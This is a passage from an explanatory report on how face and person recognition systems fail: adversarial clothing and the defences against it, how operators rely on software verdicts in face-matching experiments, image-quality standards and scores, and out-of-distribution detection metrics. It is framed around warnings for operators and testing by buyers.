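The camera still detected a face in the successful attacks, so they suit a warning better than cases where it misses the person entirely. An access gate could report that it had found a face but could not identify it, and prompt the visitor to put the phone away. On a watchlist camera, the same failure might look like a correct result for a passer-by who isn't on the list.

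### Laboratory success, sales claims and real use

Although the camera test comes close to a deployed system, it was a staged trial with cooperative volunteers, like the other physical experiments above. It shows that a product on sale can fail, but not how often people try such methods at real gates, shops or borders, or how often they succeed.

An organisation can't answer that question from its alerts alone, because a person the detector missed leaves no alert. It would have to compare the alerts with recorded video, or with a separate count of the people who came in.

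A seller's success rate needs checking before it is used as evidence. A seller could truthfully advertise a 99 per cent success rate from a simulation on one detector, even if the garment works less than 1 per cent of the time on a particular camera with a different detector. A useful claim includes the software and version, the distance, the angles and the result for ordinary clothes. Sellers of security software should meet the same standard when they say that a product resists adversarial clothing.

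### Why a check for unusual inputs can miss a designed one

A separate program could inspect the whole image and warn the operator about a strange pattern even when the person detector reports nobody. This avoids the problem of having no detection to attach a warning to. But a designer who knows about the check can look for a pattern that meets two conditions at once:

person score < detection threshold

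unusualness score < warning threshold

In an *adaptive attack*, the designer makes a pattern that both hides a person from the software and passes its check for unusual inputs. The check still helps if any pattern strong enough to hide a person also triggers it. A large pattern gives the designer more room to meet both goals.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, showed how patch size affects a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the network. The defence worked well against patches of the usual size, but gave no significant protection when they made the patches one and a half times as wide and designed them with the defence in mind.

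They then tested nine defences for Faster R-CNN on two people in printed shirts and trousers. One was adversarial training, in which developers train the detector on images altered to fool it. The trained detector missed the wearers in only 5 per cent of images when their clothes were designed to fool an undefended detector, but in 77 per cent when the clothes were designed to fool the trained one. A buyer who saw only the first result would wrongly think that the training had almost solved the problem.

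A single outfit, designed against three versions of the detector together, beat all nine defences at least 65 per cent of the time. The limit on strong signals did especially badly, failing in 95 per cent of images even when the clothes had not been designed to get round it. Two wearers are too few to give precise rates for the public, but the gap between 5 and 77 per cent is large enough to matter. An auditor should ask whether the testers knew how the defence worked when they designed the patterns.

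### Locating the patch

Another approach is to find a suspicious patch and erase it, so the detector can recognise the person behind it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared this and other kinds of defence on 11 detectors. Its main measure was average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards a detector for finding people without reporting people who aren't there. With patches in the images and no defence, the average score was 31. The three best defences raised it to about 76.

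Defences often failed to find patches that looked like natural pictures. These patches also did less harm. With no defence, average precision stayed above 70, compared with 34 for one of the stronger, less natural designs. Zheng and colleagues attribute the failures to the narrow range of patches used in training. Retraining with a wider range improved the defences by about 15 points on average. Adaptive attacks still got past many of them, although a few held up fairly well.

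One of the three best defences took about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for a live alarm. In physical tests, it also tended to misidentify people as patches, so the detector could miss someone wearing ordinary clothes.

Clothing is even harder to defend against, because the pattern can cover the whole outfit. In the clothing experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the wearers escaped detection in 96 per cent of images with or without NAPGuard, another of the three best defences against patches.

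To warn an operator, the software only has to detect the patch, not remove it. NAPGuard was the best at locating patches in the comparison, but a different defence was best at preventing attacks. Buyers of a warning system should therefore ask what share of patterns designed to mislead recognition it flags, and what share of ordinary clothes it flags by mistake.

### Adding another sensor

A thermal camera can detect someone whose clothing defeats only visible-light cameras, because the printed pattern does not show up properly as heat. The clothing made to defeat both kinds of camera removes much of that advantage. In those tests, detectors that combined the two cameras missed its wearers more often than either single-camera version of YOLOv11 did. The combined detectors also missed more people in ordinary clothes, so the comparison doesn't prove that combining cameras makes detection worse,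 but buyers have good reason to test the combination instead of assuming it is safer. The clothing still had a success rate of at least 70 per cent against eight software defences.

A sensor that does not rely on image recognition may add more protection. A turnstile or a light beam across a doorway can register a visitor whatever is printed on their shirt. It cannot identify the visitor, but if it counts someone when the camera reports nobody, the system can warn the operator about the mismatch.

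### What the absence of an alert means

An operator who sees no alert can't conclude that the room is empty, because someone may be there who isn't on the watchlist or whom the software missed. When the detector finds nobody, the display should read "no person detected" rather than "area clear", because the detector's output is the same for an empty room and a missed person. Where a missed intruder could do serious harm, staff need a check that doesn't depend on the detector, such as a patrol, a door count or someone watching the video.

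## What operators do when no warning is given

To tell whether a warning helps, a designer needs to know how well operators do without one. Several experiments have measured this by showing people two faces with the software's verdict and asking whether the faces belong to the same person. Almost all participants were members of the public with no training in comparing faces, so the results may not apply to police or border staff.

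### Masked faces and random labels

Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, tested what happens when part of a face is hidden. At a biometrics test centre in Maryland, they showed local volunteers 12 pairs of faces. The volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from "absolutely certain" the faces belonged to different people to "absolutely certain" they belonged to the same person. Most volunteers also saw a label reading "SAME PERSON" or "DIFFERENT PEOPLE", which they believed came from a face recognition algorithm. The labels were random, and half were wrong.

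The first study had 150 reviewers in three groups of about 50. One group saw ordinary faces with labels. Another saw the same pairs with a grey mask drawn over one face. A control group saw ordinary faces without labels. In a second study, 497 other people also saw masked faces but were told how accurate the algorithm was. The table shows how often reviewers answered "same person" when the faces belonged to different people.

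| What reviewers saw | Label said "different" | Label said "same" | Shift in criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 16% | 21% | 0.21 |
| Masks | 13% | 33% | 0.45 |
| Masks, algorithm described as 65% accurate | 24% | 29% | 0.16 |
| Masks, algorithm described as 95% accurate | 21% | 32% | 0.25 |

A wrong label raised the rate of false matches by five percentage points without masks and by 20 with them. The label's effect on the criterion, or readiness to say "match", also more than doubled with masks.

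Masks also made reviewers less accurate. They were right on about 80 per cent of ordinary pairs, but on only 70 per cent of masked pairs with a "different" label and 63 per cent of those with a "same" label. Their confidence did not fall, averaging 1.88 both with and without masks on a scale from 0 ("not sure") to 3 ("absolutely certain"). A supervisor therefore can't rely on operators to sound doubtful when a picture is poor.

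These reviewers could all see the masks, so they would have learned nothing new from a message that a face was partly covered. They seem to have lacked a sense of how much the covering should lower their trust in the label and in their own judgment.

No group in the first study saw masked faces without labels. This is an important gap, because without that baseline we can't say whether a "different" label reduced false matches or a "same" label caused all of the extra ones.

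### Telling people that the algorithm makes mistakes

In the second study, the researchers gave each volunteer one of two accuracy figures for the algorithm at the start and repeated it beside every pair. Both figures were false, since the labels were still right half the time. The labels had less influence than in the first study, especially on people who thought the algorithm was right only 65 per cent of the time. However, the two studies used different volunteers, and only the 65 per cent group's shift was significantly smaller than the 0.45 in the first study.

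The reviewers' accuracy stayed between 67 and 70 per cent whichever figure they had heard and whichever label they saw. They relied less on the labels in general but got no better at spotting the wrong ones. This general distrust did no harm because the labels were random. If the labels had been right 99 times in 100, it could have made the reviewers less accurate. Operators can't work out from a system's overall accuracy which of its results to doubt.

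Confidence was slightly lower in this study's masked groups (1.97 and 1.94) than in its control group (2.11). The control group saw neither masks nor labels, so any difference between the groups could explain the drop. Still, the first study's finding that confidence was unchanged may not hold everywhere.

### What a label changes in the person's judgement

These effects may occur because people read the label and stop looking at the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this in an earlier experiment at the same centre, with ordinary faces on paper forms. They analysed answers from 343 people. Some believed the labels came from a computer, some believed they came from another person, and a control group had no labels.

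If the labels had drawn attention away from the faces, sensitivity should have fallen, but it was 1.39 without labels, 1.24 with "same" labels and 1.38 with "different" labels, differences within the margin of error. The labels did shift the criterion, meaning how readily people called a pair a match. People called 25 per cent of the different-person pairs a match when the label said "same", and 17 per cent when it said "different". They also recognised more of the true matches under a "same" label, 72 per cent against 66. Among people near the middle of the scale, the label shifted answers by about a full step, enough to turn "I am not sure" into "I am somewhat certain this is the same person".

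Overall accuracy was between 73 and 75 per cent with or without labels, as one would expect when half the labels are wrong. The experiment shows how labels bias people, but not whether a good system would help them.

Before the task, 18 per cent of those asked about other people's ability to identify a face said they did not trust it, compared with 8 per cent of those asked about a computer's ability. Yet labels from the two sources influenced people almost equally. Asking officers whether they trust the software may therefore tell an agency little about how much it influences them. Telling officers to ignore the result may not prevent that influence. In a 2018 experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, people followed the labels even when told to ignore them.

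### People with an accurate system do worse than the system

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, gave people advice from a system that was usually right. In five online experiments, UK residents judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84 with the system's answer on screen. The answers came from a real neural network, but because it made no mistakes on these faces, the researchers changed its answer on a few pairs, usually the ones that were hardest for it. In most of the experiments, participants knew exactly how often the system would be right.

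The table gives the main results and those of two later experiments that used different sets of faces. The last three columns show the percentage of pairs judged correctly.

| Experiment | People alone | People with the system | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, very accurate system | 75.5 | 83.5 | 97.6 |
| Accurate system, accuracy stated | 76.6 | 84.0 | 92.9 |
| Accurate system, accuracy not stated | 74.3 | 81.2 | 92.9 |
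| Poor system, accuracy stated | 73.9 | 73.6 | 54.8 |
| Poor system, accuracy not stated | 76.0 | 75.0 | 54.8 |
| System that fails on easy pairs | 75.3 | 82.9 | 90.5 |
| System that fails on hard pairs | 76.5 | 83.1 | 90.5 |
| Trust experiment (2024) | 82.2 | 91.3 | 95.0 |
| Time-pressure experiment (2025) | 65.3 | 78.9 | 92.3 |

An accurate system always improved people's answers, but they always scored lower than the system did. In the first row, the average person made about 14 mistakes in 84 pairs. Copying the system would have produced two, so at least 12 of the 14 must have come from overruling a correct verdict. Adding a similarity score to each verdict made no significant difference.

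When the system gave a wrong verdict on a pair, people usually judged that pair less accurately than they had without help. Carragher and Hancock also tested a system that failed only on easy pairs, which at least 89 per cent of people had judged correctly on their own. They predicted that participants would correct these errors, accept the other verdicts and be more accurate than the system. Instead, accuracy fell on the easy pairs too, although by less than on hard ones, and participants were again less accurate than the system.

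The poor system, which was right only slightly more often than a coin toss, did people no measurable harm, even when they had been told only that it would be right on "most" trials. People can apparently tell that a system is generally bad if it keeps contradicting what they can plainly see. A deployed system that works well on good photographs but fails on the occasional blurred one gives its operators much less evidence of the problem, because its record looks excellent until a blurred one arrives.

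### Who benefits most from the system

Large differences between people don't show up in averages. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, asked 160 Americans, before they used the system, whether they trusted it. The 130 who did gained a median of 10 percentage points from its help, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who did not.

Each participant saw two pairs with wrong verdicts. Those who trusted the system judged an average of 1.06 of these two pairs correctly, compared with 1.33 for those who distrusted it. On similar pairs without a verdict, both groups had scored about 1.56. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and two pairs per person is very little data. They also measured trust rather than assigning it, so something else about the trusting participants could explain the difference.

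Nearly half of the participants matched or beat the system's 95 per cent accuracy, and 15 of them got every pair right. This group had also done better without the system, averaging 86 per cent against 79 for the rest. People who trusted the system more tended to score higher with its help. An agency could look for such people when hiring, but it should test them with real pairs of faces, because participants' confidence in their own ability was almost unrelated to how well they did.

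The participants also expected to do worse than the system. They knew it would be right 95 per cent of the time, but on average they predicted they would score 81.5 per cent with its help.

### Time pressure

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, cite targets of 40 to 70 seconds for border officers to process each passenger, and officers have to do much more in that time than check the photograph. They showed 129 Americans pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the system's answer, and then gave their final answer without seeing the faces again.

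The system helped people more when they had less time. They changed their answer on 17.7 per cent of pairs after a two-second look and on 14.8 per cent after ten seconds. With the system's help, they were 77.6 per cent accurate at two seconds and 79.8 per cent at ten, so it made up for nearly all the accuracy they lost by having less time.

It is unclear whether haste also makes people accept more of the system's errors. After a wrong verdict, people's accuracy fell by 44 per cent of its starting value at two seconds, 45 per cent at five and 31 per cent at ten. But only two pairs at each speed had wrong verdicts, and the difference between speeds was not statistically significant. The team had first run an easier version of the whole experiment, in which the results pointed the same way but the effects were too small to be significant.

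People who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's answer on 30 per cent of pairs when the system was right, and on 33 per cent when it was wrong. Those who had said "definitely" switched on 6.7 per cent of pairs in both cases. These rates depend partly on how often the person and the system initially disagreed, but they suggest that people switched because they doubted themselves, and that they could not tell when the system was wrong. The share of "definitely" answers rose from 34 to 44 per cent after people saw the system's verdict.

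The study's design may exaggerate this reliance because its participants, unlike an officer with a traveller at the desk, could not look again when the software's result differed from their own.

### Difficult pairs and a failing system

If people follow the software because they doubt themselves, a bad system should do the most damage on hard pictures. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) tested this in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* with 320 people in five European countries. Each participant judged 30 pairs of faces, saw the system's suggestion and could then change their answer. The researchers used one set of normal difficulty and one hard set, and created inaccurate systems by reversing a good system's scores.

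A system that was right only 5 per cent of the time lowered people's accuracy from 64 to 61 per cent on normal pairs and from 54 to 38 per cent on hard pairs. A system that was right 95 per cent of the time raised accuracy on hard pairs from 58 to 65 per cent, a smaller change than the inaccurate system caused. People who judged normal pairs rated the more accurate systems as more useful, but on hard pairs, accurate and inaccurate systems got similar ratings.

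This helps to explain why Carragher and Hancock's poor system did no harm. Their participants got about three-quarters of the pairs right on their own, so they could notice that the system was often wrong. On the hard pairs here, people working alone were right only a little more than half the time, so they had little to check the system against.

Each group had only 20 people, and their scores varied widely, so small differences between groups mean little. The drop from 54 to 38 is harder to dismiss, but it is mainly evidence about missed matches. Because 24 of the 30 pairs showed the same person, most of the bad system's advice was to reject a true match. People may not be as easily persuaded to accept a false one.

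The experiment also included a system that got worse as people used it, from 95 per cent correct on the first ten pairs to 50 per cent on the next ten and 5 per cent on the last. Among people who didn't know about the decline, accuracy on normal pairs fell from 71 to 67 per cent after they saw the system's suggestions. Another group saw a notice each time a new "machine" took over, but weren't told whether it was better or worse. Their accuracy went from 70 to 69 per cent. The groups were so small that this result is only suggestive, but agencies replace their face recognition software from time to time and could tell operators about the change with almost no effort.

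### Do people notice an unfamiliar input by themselves?

Operators might not need a warning if they could see for themselves that an input was unlike the system's training data. Most experiments on this question come from outside face recognition. Researchers often call a change in the kind of inputs a model receives *covariate shift*, as Chiang and Yin (2021) do in *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models*.

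Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, gave people two kinds of task: predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, with help from a model, and identifying someone's profession from a short biography. In the first, the unfamiliar cases might be, for example, young defendants when the model had been trained only on older ones.

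On the reoffending task, people agreed with the model less often when the case was unfamiliar to it, and they were also less likely to accept its wrong predictions. Occasionally they did slightly better than the model on these cases. On the biographies, however, people agreed with the model more often when the case was unfamiliar to it. A designer therefore can't assume that people will become more careful when an input is unfamiliar to the model. A signal may help them. In a health study, *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), a score that marked unfamiliar inputs helped participants decide when to trust a model, especially when the inputs were images.

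Faces pose a further difficulty because the pictures that software gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (2025), by the three researchers who ran the experiment on difficult pairs, used 363 pairs on which at least one of two models had failed and 180 on which both had succeeded. Three people judged each pair without help. When both pictures showed the same person, human mistakes were concentrated on the pairs that the models had also got wrong.

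People did much better with pictures of two different people. They wrongly called fewer than 5 per cent of these pairs a match, although they were less confident about the pairs that had fooled a model. This is encouraging for human review, with two reservations. Some of the pairs that fooled the models showed people who differed visibly in apparent gender or ethnicity, so the mistake was easy to see. The reviewers also saw no label marking the faces as a match.

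### From the laboratory to trained staff

Carragher and Hancock review several studies of professionals, which give little reason to expect them to do better than paid online volunteers. In a 2014 study by the psychologist David White and colleagues, passport officers were on average no better than untrained people at matching unfamiliar faces. Individual officers' scores varied widely, from 57 to 95 per cent.

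A 2015 study by White, Dunn and colleagues is closer to police work, because participants had to search a list of the eight most similar faces that commercial software had picked from a database of millions. Participants found the right person in 45 per cent of the searches where that person was listed. Where the person was absent, they correctly rejected all eight faces in 45 per cent of searches and picked a stranger in the rest. Passport staff who used such software in their daily work made mistakes on more than half of the trials, as did students. In a 2018 study by Heyer and colleagues, both novices and professional reviewers made more mistakes as the list grew longer.

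Newer software has probably improved some of these figures and worsened others. A modern algorithm is more likely to put the right person on the list, but when that person is absent, the strangers it lists may look more like them.

Forensic facial examiners, who compare faces in detail and may spend weeks on a case, reliably outperform novices. Hua and colleagues note that even examiners did worse when they had two seconds to look at a pair instead of 30. Examiners' results are therefore a poor guide to how well a guard can compare faces when a watchlist camera sends an alert.

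Real operators also have more at stake than volunteers earning a few pounds for an online task. An officer who might put an innocent person in jail could look harder, but none of the experiments with software verdicts tested this. Carragher and Hancock point out that many professionals have only average ability even when they have good reason to try hard, so motivation alone may not help much.

Errors are also far rarer in real use. The European border agency requires passport gates to wrongly accept fewer than 0.1 per cent of impostors and wrongly reject fewer than 5 per cent of genuine travellers. In the experiments, the system was wrong on 2 to 95 per cent of pairs. Trust seems to depend on how accurate people find the system. In one of Barragan and colleagues' groups, which was told the algorithm was 65 per cent accurate, the share who trusted it fell from 69 to 45 per cent after 12 pairs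 with random labels. In the 2024 experiment, where the system was right 95 per cent of the time, average trust rose slightly. Officers who have used an accurate system for years may trust it more than the volunteers did, and may be less prepared when it fails.

Experience could also push officers the other way. At a passport gate, most travellers sent to an officer are genuine people the gate failed to recognise. Howard and colleagues suggest that officers may get into the habit of explaining away and overruling these rejections, which would let through the rare impostor the gate had correctly stopped.

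The false matches are also likely to be harder to spot than those in the experiments. Barragan and colleagues report that none of their pairs would have fooled a modern commercial algorithm. When current software does confuse two people, they usually look alike to humans too. Reviewers in the masked group rejected a wrong "same person" label about two-thirds of the time, and officers faced with a true lookalike may do worse. Looking at the faces for longer may not help much. In the Dillon case, the evidence against the match, such as how far away he lived, was not in either picture.

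## Detecting an input the system cannot handle

The volunteers in those experiments did not reliably become more doubtful when a picture was poor, so operators may need software to flag poor pictures. It can inspect the picture before the search, or use numbers that the recognition network produces as it processes the face.

### Measuring the picture

The international standard ISO/IEC 29794-5 sets out measurements of face image quality. As *FaceOracle* (2025) explains, the standard's *unified quality score* rates the whole image, while each *component* measures one property, such as head pose, uneven lighting or how much of the face is covered. The unified score runs from 0 to 100, and a higher number predicts better recognition, according to Christoph Busch's *Face Image Quality Assessment*.

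Anyone can run these checks with OFIQ (Open Source Face Image Quality), a free program that serves as the standard's reference implementation. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2025), a NIST report, traces the checks to photo rules for passports and for the European Union's entry-exit system, which registers foreign visitors at the border. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) describes a project to write open-source quality software for that system and contribute the results to the standard. Buyers outside border control should therefore choose the checks that suit their own images, since a plain background matters in a passport photo but is irrelevant to a frame from a shop camera.

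The distance between the eyes, in pixels, is one of the simplest measurements, but it shrinks with the cosine of the angle as the head turns. Eyes that are 80 pixels apart from the front appear about 61 pixels apart at 40 degrees. Software can correct for this if it measures the angle well.

More pixels also do not always mean more detail. Enlarging a picture to twice its width doubles the eye distance and adds no information about the face. A phone photo of a screen, like those police allegedly used in the Dillon case, can have plenty of pixels between the eyes and still show only a blurred face. NIST's tests therefore relate blur to the size of the face:

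B = σ / IED

Here σ is the standard deviation of the blur and IED is the distance between the eyes, both in pixels. A 2-pixel blur gives B = 0.02 on a face with 100 pixels between the eyes, and 0.05 on a face with 40. In preliminary results from *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* (Yang, 2025), the similarity scores of genuine pairs fell as B rose from near zero to 0.04.

### How accurately software measures each defect

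NIST tests how accurately software measures the covered share of a face, using images that the developers have never seen. The correct share is the covered area divided by the area of the face between the eyebrows and the chin. By August 2025, NIST had run the current version of this test on 23 algorithms, and their average errors ranged from 0.06 to 0.34. OFIQ's error was 0.06, so it would typically measure a face that is 40 per cent covered as 34 to 46 per cent covered. An error of 0.34 is large enough to confuse a bare face with one that is a third covered. But the test has only 30 images, mostly front-facing and well lit, so even the good results are weak evidence of how accurately the software would measure a face covered by a scarf and seen from a ceiling camera.

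The blur tests are much larger. NIST blurred mugshots with software to make 8,000 test images, and later added 1,772 photographs blurred by air turbulence. The table shows how well six algorithms' sharpness measurements followed the true amount of blur. A perfect result is −1, which means measured sharpness always fell as blur increased.

| Algorithm | Blur added by software | Blur from air turbulence |
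|---|---|---|
| OFIQ | −0.82 | −0.61 |
| QazSmartVision.AI 000 | −0.84 | −0.80 |
| Neurotechnology 005 | −0.74 | −0.90 |
| ROC 008 | −0.73 | −0.11 |
| Idemia 003 | −0.80 | +0.33 |
| Dermalog 002 | −0.76 | +0.35 |

All six algorithms look similar on artificial blur. On natural blur from turbulence, the Idemia and Dermalog algorithms tended to rate the more blurred photographs as sharper. Turbulence mostly affects distant views and, like artificial blur, may not represent the blur from a badly focused shop camera. A buyer should therefore test sharpness checks on pictures from the camera that will use them.

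Some measurements also vary with skin colour. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) found no noticeable difference between skin tones in OFIQ's unified score, but darker skin scored lower on the components for average brightness and for the range between dark and light. A message such as "picture too dark" could therefore appear more often for people with dark skin, even in good lighting, and an auditor who checked only the unified score would miss the disparity.

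### One score for the whole picture

NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* describes two ways a quality score can be wrong. It can rate a good image as poor, so someone wastes time getting another, or rate a poor image as good, which leads to recognition errors.

NIST tests how well a quality score predicts failure by discarding the lowest-scoring images and measuring how far the rate of missed matches falls among the rest. It plots this rate against the share of images discarded. Yang gives an example with eight pictures, three of which the recognition software fails to match.

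| Lowest-scoring pictures discarded | Pictures left | Missed matches left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 20% |

The error rate rises after the second discard because that picture would have matched. A perfect quality score would have ranked the three failures lowest, so discarding three pictures would have cut the error rate to zero. Here one failure remains because its quality score, 74, was the third highest of the eight.

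NIST's main test compares webcam photos from airport arrivals with good visa-style photos, using 15 recognition algorithms at a threshold where they miss 1 per cent of genuine pairs. *Ranked #1 for FATE by NIST*, a page by Daon, reports that the company's image-quality software performed best, cutting the miss rate to 0.30 per cent after testers discarded the worst 5 per cent of images. For every 10,000 pictures, testers would discard 500 and remove about 71 of the 100 missed matches. The other 429 or so discarded pictures would have matched. An airport officer can take another picture, but a detective with a single frame would lose a usable search.

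Results are worse on photos from self-service kiosks, where pose and lighting vary more. NIST also finds that quality software is better at identifying the very worst images than the worst 5 per cent. Progress has been gradual, and in September 2025 Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions* reported that some entries from 2022 were still in the top five in several categories. Daon led on the airport photos after 5 per cent were discarded, but Pixel Solutions led on the kiosk photos, so buyers should check the results for the kind of camera closest to their own.

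For police searches, these results leave out the more dangerous error, the false match, because they count only missed matches.

### Scores that use the recognition network

*Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of quality: how clear a picture looks to people and how useful it is to recognition software. An artificially sharpened picture may look clearer without containing any more information about the real face. Several methods therefore learn to estimate quality from the behaviour of recognition software. FaceQnet, for example, learns from the similarity scores that a recognition model gives to training images.

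SER-FIQ measures how stable a face's template is. It runs the same picture through the network many times, each time switching off a random selection of the network's units, a technique called *dropout*. A clear face should produce nearly the same template every time, while the templates of a badly blurred face scatter. The score is

q = 2 / (1 + e^D)

where q is the quality, D is the average distance between the templates and e is about 2.718. If the templates are all identical, D is 0 and q is 1. If D is 1, q falls to about 0.54.

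MagFace needs only one run. A template is a list of numbers, so it has a direction and a length, like an arrow. Recognition software commonly compares only the directions. MagFace's developers trained its network to produce longer templates for faces that are easier to recognise, so the length can serve as a quality score:

‖t‖ = √(t₁² + t₂² + … + tₙ²)

where t₁ to tₙ are the numbers in the template t. Two numbers are enough to show the idea. The templates (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) point in exactly the same direction, so the software would treat them as a perfect match. Their lengths are 5 and 1, which MagFace would read as a large difference in quality.

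*ViT-FIQA* (2025) compares such scores by the area under a curve that plots error against images discarded, where a smaller area is better. At a false match rate of one in a thousand, the average area over six sets of face photographs was 0.024 for SER-FIQ, 0.025 for MagFace, 0.051 for FaceQnet and 0.064 for BRISQUE, a general measure of picture quality. SER-FIQ and MagFace are nearly tied, so speed is a reasonable basis for choosing between them, and MagFace is faster because it needs only one run.

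Other methods also take their score from the network. *Radial Distortion in Face Images* (2025) describes one that compares how close a training image is to the centre of its own person's images with how close it is to the nearest other person's centre. *FROQ* (2025) averages values from the network's intermediate layers during an ordinary recognition run, after calibration on a set of faces. A customer whose recognition software comes as a sealed product can't read those values. They could run a second network for quality, but its score would measure how difficult the picture was for that network, which may differ from the one doing the search.

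### General scores for unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have developed many general scores for out-of-distribution inputs, mostly for *classifiers*, networks that sort images into a fixed list of classes such as "cat" and "truck". A classifier first gives each class k a raw number, f_k, called a *logit*. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(f_k) / Σⱼ e^(f_j)

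where p_k is the probability of class k and Σⱼ means the sum over every class j on the list.

The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*, the largest of the p_k. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks, 2016) showed that this score tends to be lower for misclassified and unfamiliar inputs than for correctly classified ones, so a low score is a reason to warn the operator.

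The *energy* score uses the logits directly:

E = −log Σ_k e^(f_k)

where log is the natural logarithm. A higher energy means a less familiar input. Energy keeps information that softmax discards. Suppose one image produces the logits 10, 2 and 1, and another produces 4, −4 and −5. The gaps between the logits are the same, so both images get a maximum probability of 99.95 per cent. But their energies are about −10 and −4, and the second image counts as less familiar.

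Two other scores use the network's *features*, the list of numbers it computes just before the logits. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an image's features lie from the centre of the nearest class:

M = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z is the image's feature list, μ_c is the average feature list of training images in class c, and min_c takes the smallest result across the classes. S is the covariance matrix, which records how widely the features normally spread in each direction, and S⁻¹ is its inverse. The small ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works. The formula measures how far the features are from average relative to their normal spread. If the features vary independently, a feature 2 units from average adds 1 to M when its normal spread is 2, but 16 when its normal spread is 0.5.

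The *nearest-neighbour distance* does without class averages:

N = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

where z₍ₖ₎ is the feature list of the k-th closest training image and the double bars mean the length of the difference. If k is 50, the score is the distance to the fiftieth closest image, so a single odd training image can't make a strange input look familiar.

### Why these scores do not carry over directly to faces

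Developers often train a face recognition network as a classifier, with each person in the training photographs as a class. After training, they discard the final layer and keep the templates. Almost nobody the police or a border agency searches for appears in the training photographs. The system therefore has no suitable logits for calculating maximum softmax probability or energy. Even if the developer restored the final layer, a low probability would show only that the person was not in the training photographs, which is normal.

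Applying softmax to the similarity scores of the people in the gallery instead would only compare those people with one another. If the right person were missing, a lookalike could still get a high probability by scoring well above everyone else. That probability would also change whenever the agency added faces to the gallery.

The distance scores can work on templates if the reference points are chosen carefully. The average template of each training person is a poor reference point, because training pushes different people's templates apart, and an ordinary new face may be far from all of these averages. The distance to the nearest gallery face adds no information beyond the top match score, because for templates scaled to length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × the cosine similarity.

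That score is also a weak test of whether the person is in the gallery, as Bhatta and colleagues found. In *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, Günther, Cruz and Rudd (2017) described the belief that a threshold on such scores solves the problem well as a widespread misconception. They got better results with an *extreme value machine*, a statistical model that estimates how likely a probe is to belong to a known person. Their test used a public set of face photographs and 2017 software, so the size of the advantage may have changed.

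An image quality check alone can't detect every input that a face search system cannot handle. *Holistic Uncertainty Estimation For Open-Set Recognition* (2024) points out that a quality score takes no account of how closely the people in the gallery resemble one another. If the gallery contains identical twins, even a perfect photograph of one of them can produce an uncertain answer. A warning system for face search therefore needs to check the gallery result as well as the picture.

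### How to read a detector's test results

Most papers on these detectors report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 50 per cent and a perfect detector scores 100.

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a deployed system uses one, so designers also need the false alarm rate at 95 per cent detection. To find it, they set the threshold so that the detector flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar images, then measure the share of normal images it also flags. The table converts one measure into the other, assuming that scores for normal and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of the same width.

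| AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|
| 60% | 90% |
| 75% | 76% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 98% | 10% |

Even a detector with a seemingly good AUROC of 90 per cent would flag more than two in five normal pictures to catch 95 per cent of those the system cannot handle.

Papers often label a related measure FPR95, but its definition varies. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the share of unfamiliar images a system accepts when it accepts 95 per cent of normal images. This definition fixes the false alarm rate at 5 per cent and measures missed warnings. Anyone comparing products should ask which rate the tester held fixed.

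### Results on blur and other realistic changes

For years, researchers tested detectors mainly on new kinds of object, such as an aeroplane shown to a network trained only on cats and dogs. As late as June 2025, *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* presented what was, to its authors' knowledge, the first comprehensive benchmark of a standard group of detectors on covariate shift, which for cameras means familiar subjects in different conditions.

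*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tested the four general scores on such changes. The normal images came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects rather than faces. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Detector | New photographs of the same objects | AI-generated images | Drawings and other artistic versions | Noise, blur and compression |
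|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 57.5 | 59.2 | 67.0 | 74.7 |
| Energy | 54.3 | 53.2 | 72.5 | 73.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 58.6 | 59.4 | 86.0 | 75.1 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 58.3 | 59.5 | 86.0 | 75.0 |
| S-PUNA, trained for each change | 96.4 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 99.7 |

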